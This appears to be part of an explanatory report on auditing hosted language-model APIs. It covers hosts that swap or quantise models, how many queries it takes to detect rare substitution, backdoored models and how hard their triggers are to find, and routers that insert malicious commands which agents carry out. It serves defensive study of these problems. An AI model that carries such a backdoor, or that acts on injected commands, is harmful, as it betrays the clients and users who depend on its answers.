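Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried this with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The test typically detected quantised or watermarked versions of a model 77.4 per cent of the time. It performed much worse when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected most swaps between entirely different models every time, but caught some swaps within the Llama family only about 75 per cent of the time.

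### Commercial hosts of Llama models in 2024

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer a particular model. The endpoints belonged to nine companies that claimed to serve one or more of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the published model. Eleven failed, including all of Perplexity's. The answers from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from the published model's about as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

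A failed test doesn't show what the company changed. Quantisation, a different sampling method or a software error could each explain it. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that the company didn't know about the audit before publication.

Querying the most expensive endpoint cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the prompts. The client also needs reference answers, so it must run the model itself or find a host it already trusts. For a proprietary model, the reference can be the owner's official service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used such references to test relays, which resell access to other companies' models. It estimates that 250 requests to a relay cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, once the client has stored the reference answers.

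### Audits from 2026

A later audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examined three unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without regional restrictions. Eleven of their 24 endpoints failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

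*KBF* (2026) reports similar checks on eleven relay platforms, where 12 of 42 endpoints failed. Ten of the 12 were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive proprietary models in the audit. This fits the suspicion that relays substitute models to save money.

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) found far fewer problems on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts. Parikh asked 94 models 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a bird", and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Forty answers were enough to identify the right model out of the 94 in 92.5 per cent of cases. In October 2026, he applied the method to 96 endpoints advertised as serving open models, and 92 matched the advertised model. The audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20, or 7.5 cents per endpoint.

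One of the four exceptions was advertised as Llama 4 Maverick but apparently served Google's Gemma 4. Two of its three answers identified the model as Gemma 4, and the token counts billed for three test messages matched Gemma 4's exactly. The host said it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. A second exception behaved like the advertised model with its reasoning mode turned off. Parikh could not determine what the other two were serving.

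Gao, Liang and Guestrin's 2024 audit tested for any difference from the reference, while Parikh's 2026 audit tested which known model was the closest match. A quantised model could fail the first test and pass the second, so the audits don't show that hosts became more honest between 2024 and 2026.

The stricter test also falsely flags honest hosts more often. *AgentProv* (2026) points out that a system prompt alone can make a text-based test reject the correct model. According to Parikh, that study found that Model Equality Testing rejected the correct model 67 per cent of the time when the host had added a prompt.

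Such additions are common, and the client can sometimes detect them from the bill. A one-line question that counted as 12 input tokens for GPT-4o counted as 1,247 for Grok 4.7, so something had added a long text to it. But a normal bill doesn't rule out hidden instructions, because Parikh also found five models that knew the current date even though the bill showed no extra tokens.

### Rare substitutions and the number of queries

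A host can save money by sending a share q of requests to a cheaper model. The client's chance of getting at least one answer from that model follows the same formula as the chance of a trigger appearing in a random test set. For a 95 per cent chance, the client needs about 3/q queries.

This is enough only if the client can recognise a single wrong answer. Suppose instead that the genuine model answers "lavender" half the time when asked to name a smell, and the cheaper model never does. The substitution lowers the frequency of "lavender" by q/2. After n queries, the random error in the measured frequency is about 1/(2√n). The client needs n = 9/q² queries for the drop to be three times this error. The prices below assume Parikh's average of about 0.02 cents per call.

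| Share of answers changed | Queries if one changed answer is recognisable | Price | Queries if only the frequency changes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | under 1 cent | 900 | $0.18 |
| 1% | 299 | 6 cents | 90,000 | $18 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $0.58 | 9 million | $1,800 |
| One in a million | 3 million | $580 | 9 trillion | $1.8 billion |

Detecting frequency changes would take fewer queries with more revealing questions, but a substitution that is ten times rarer would still take 100 times as many.

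*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusts Model Equality Testing to tolerate honest differences in settings. In the paper's experiments, the adjusted test used 200 requests and never detected a host that substituted another model for 10 per cent of its answers.

One auditing method scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. Legitimate changes in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor corrects for a common shift and then counts the answers that still stand out. In the hardest of the four main tests, 200 requests were enough to detect substitution 9 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of answers were substituted, 33 per cent of the time at 10 per cent, and 73 per cent of the time at 25 per cent. In the easiest test, the method always detected substitution at 10 per cent. An audit cost less than 16 cents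 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor, but the auditor needs the claimed model's weights to calculate the scores.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that Cai and colleagues showed in 2025 that a host can escape query-based tests by quantising the model, substituting another at random or evading benchmarks. They also showed that methods for identifying a model from its answers miss quantised versions. Because a provider that recognises a test can answer it with the genuine model, the rank-based test avoids recognisable patterns of queries, but it requires an authentic local copy of the model. Cai and colleagues concluded, in Parikh's summary, that software-only checks are unreliable, and they proposed secure hardware instead.

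Regular testing at least shortens the time a change can go unnoticed. At 7 cents a test, checking one endpoint daily would cost about $25 a year. If the interface also returns the model's token probabilities, tests can detect a much smaller change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that detects a single step of fine-tuning from one output token per request, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

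### The right model with a backdoor

An identity test can show that a host serves a different model, but it reveals little about a backdoor whose trigger the client never sends. If the published model already contains a backdoor, an honest host will serve it and pass the test. A dishonest host can also pass by wrapping the genuine model in code that changes the answer only when the trigger appears.

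A host that plants a backdoor by fine-tuning runs a larger risk of detection. Gao, Liang and Guestrin fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 programming examples and then tested it on passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the examples, their test detected the change more than half the time, even though the passages were unrelated to the examples. A client could therefore detect a backdoored model with ordinary prompts, but would learn only that the model had changed. An edit to a few neurons, like Lazarus, changes ordinary answers much less and would probably pass the test.

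To find the backdoor itself, the client has to find an input that activates it. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculate how many queries this takes for a classifier when the client already knows which label the attacker wants. If a share ρ of candidate triggers works and the client accepts a risk δ of failure, it is enough to draw

(1/ρ) · ln(2/δ)

candidates at random. If one in a million works and δ is 5 per cent, that is about 3.7 million candidates. The client also has to try each one on several inputs. If working triggers succeed on at least 80 per cent of inputs and the others on at most 20 per cent, the formula gives 109 inputs per candidate, or about 400 million queries in all. Giving up early on hopeless candidates would save many of these.

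A cleverer search can use fewer queries only if failed attempts also provide information. Hwang and Seok constructed sets of 24 possible backdoored classifiers, each with its own trigger. In one set, the wrong labels narrowed the possibilities quickly, and the best strategy needed at most four queries. In another, it needed up to seven. When the client learned only whether the attacker's label had appeared, both sets could take 23 queries, because each failure eliminated only one possibility. A client testing a language model whose trigger works like a password faces much the same problem.

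*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a language model ignore a marked part of its input. Auditors who examined only the model's outputs failed to detect the backdoor unless they knew the trigger, in which case a direct query was enough to reveal it.

### Sending the same request to several hosts

A client can guard against a backdoor without knowing its trigger by sending each real request to several hosts. Suppose a bank sends every loan application to three hosts. If an application contains a trigger, only the host with the backdoor should approve the loan. The bank can follow the majority or have a person review every disagreement.

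Comparing answers from three hosts costs the bank about three times as much and reveals the application to three companies. The hosts must also be independent. Two of them may be relays that forward requests to the same machine, and hosts that all downloaded the same backdoored weights will agree on the wrong answer. The bank could use models from different developers instead, but these would presumably disagree more often on ordinary applications.

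Outputs can differ between hosts of the same model. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a local copy and found substantial differences, which it interprets as signs of different configurations rather than worse quality. Parikh also compared each OpenRouter endpoint with other hosts of the same model. This flagged 22 of the 96 endpoints, but 18 of those still matched the model they claimed to serve.

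Comparing answers from different hosts is easiest when each answer is a simple decision. Even then, if honest hosts disagree on 2 per cent of a million applications, the bank has 20,000 to review. When the answers are longer texts, the client needs a person or another model to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

### Restricting what an answer can do

The client can also arrange its own systems so that a malicious answer does little harm. Microsoft's advice on Lazarus, to restrict an agent's permissions and have a person approve risky commands, also applies to hosted models. It helps, too, when someone alters commands on their way from the model. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that an agent will carry out these commands like any others. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey which found that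 nine of 428 routers (services that pass requests from agents to models) inserted malicious commands. The attack works best when the user lets the agent act without asking permission.

A bank could let the model approve loans of up to £5,000 and send larger ones to an employee. The rule runs on the bank's own computers, so it works whether the backdoor is in the weights, a wrapper or a router, and the bank doesn't need to know the trigger. If 500 applications a month exceed the limit and each takes 20 minutes to review, the reviews take about 167 hours a month. An attacker could still collect many small loans, so the bank would also need a limit on the total that the model can approve in a day. On busy days, that limit would delay honest applicants too.
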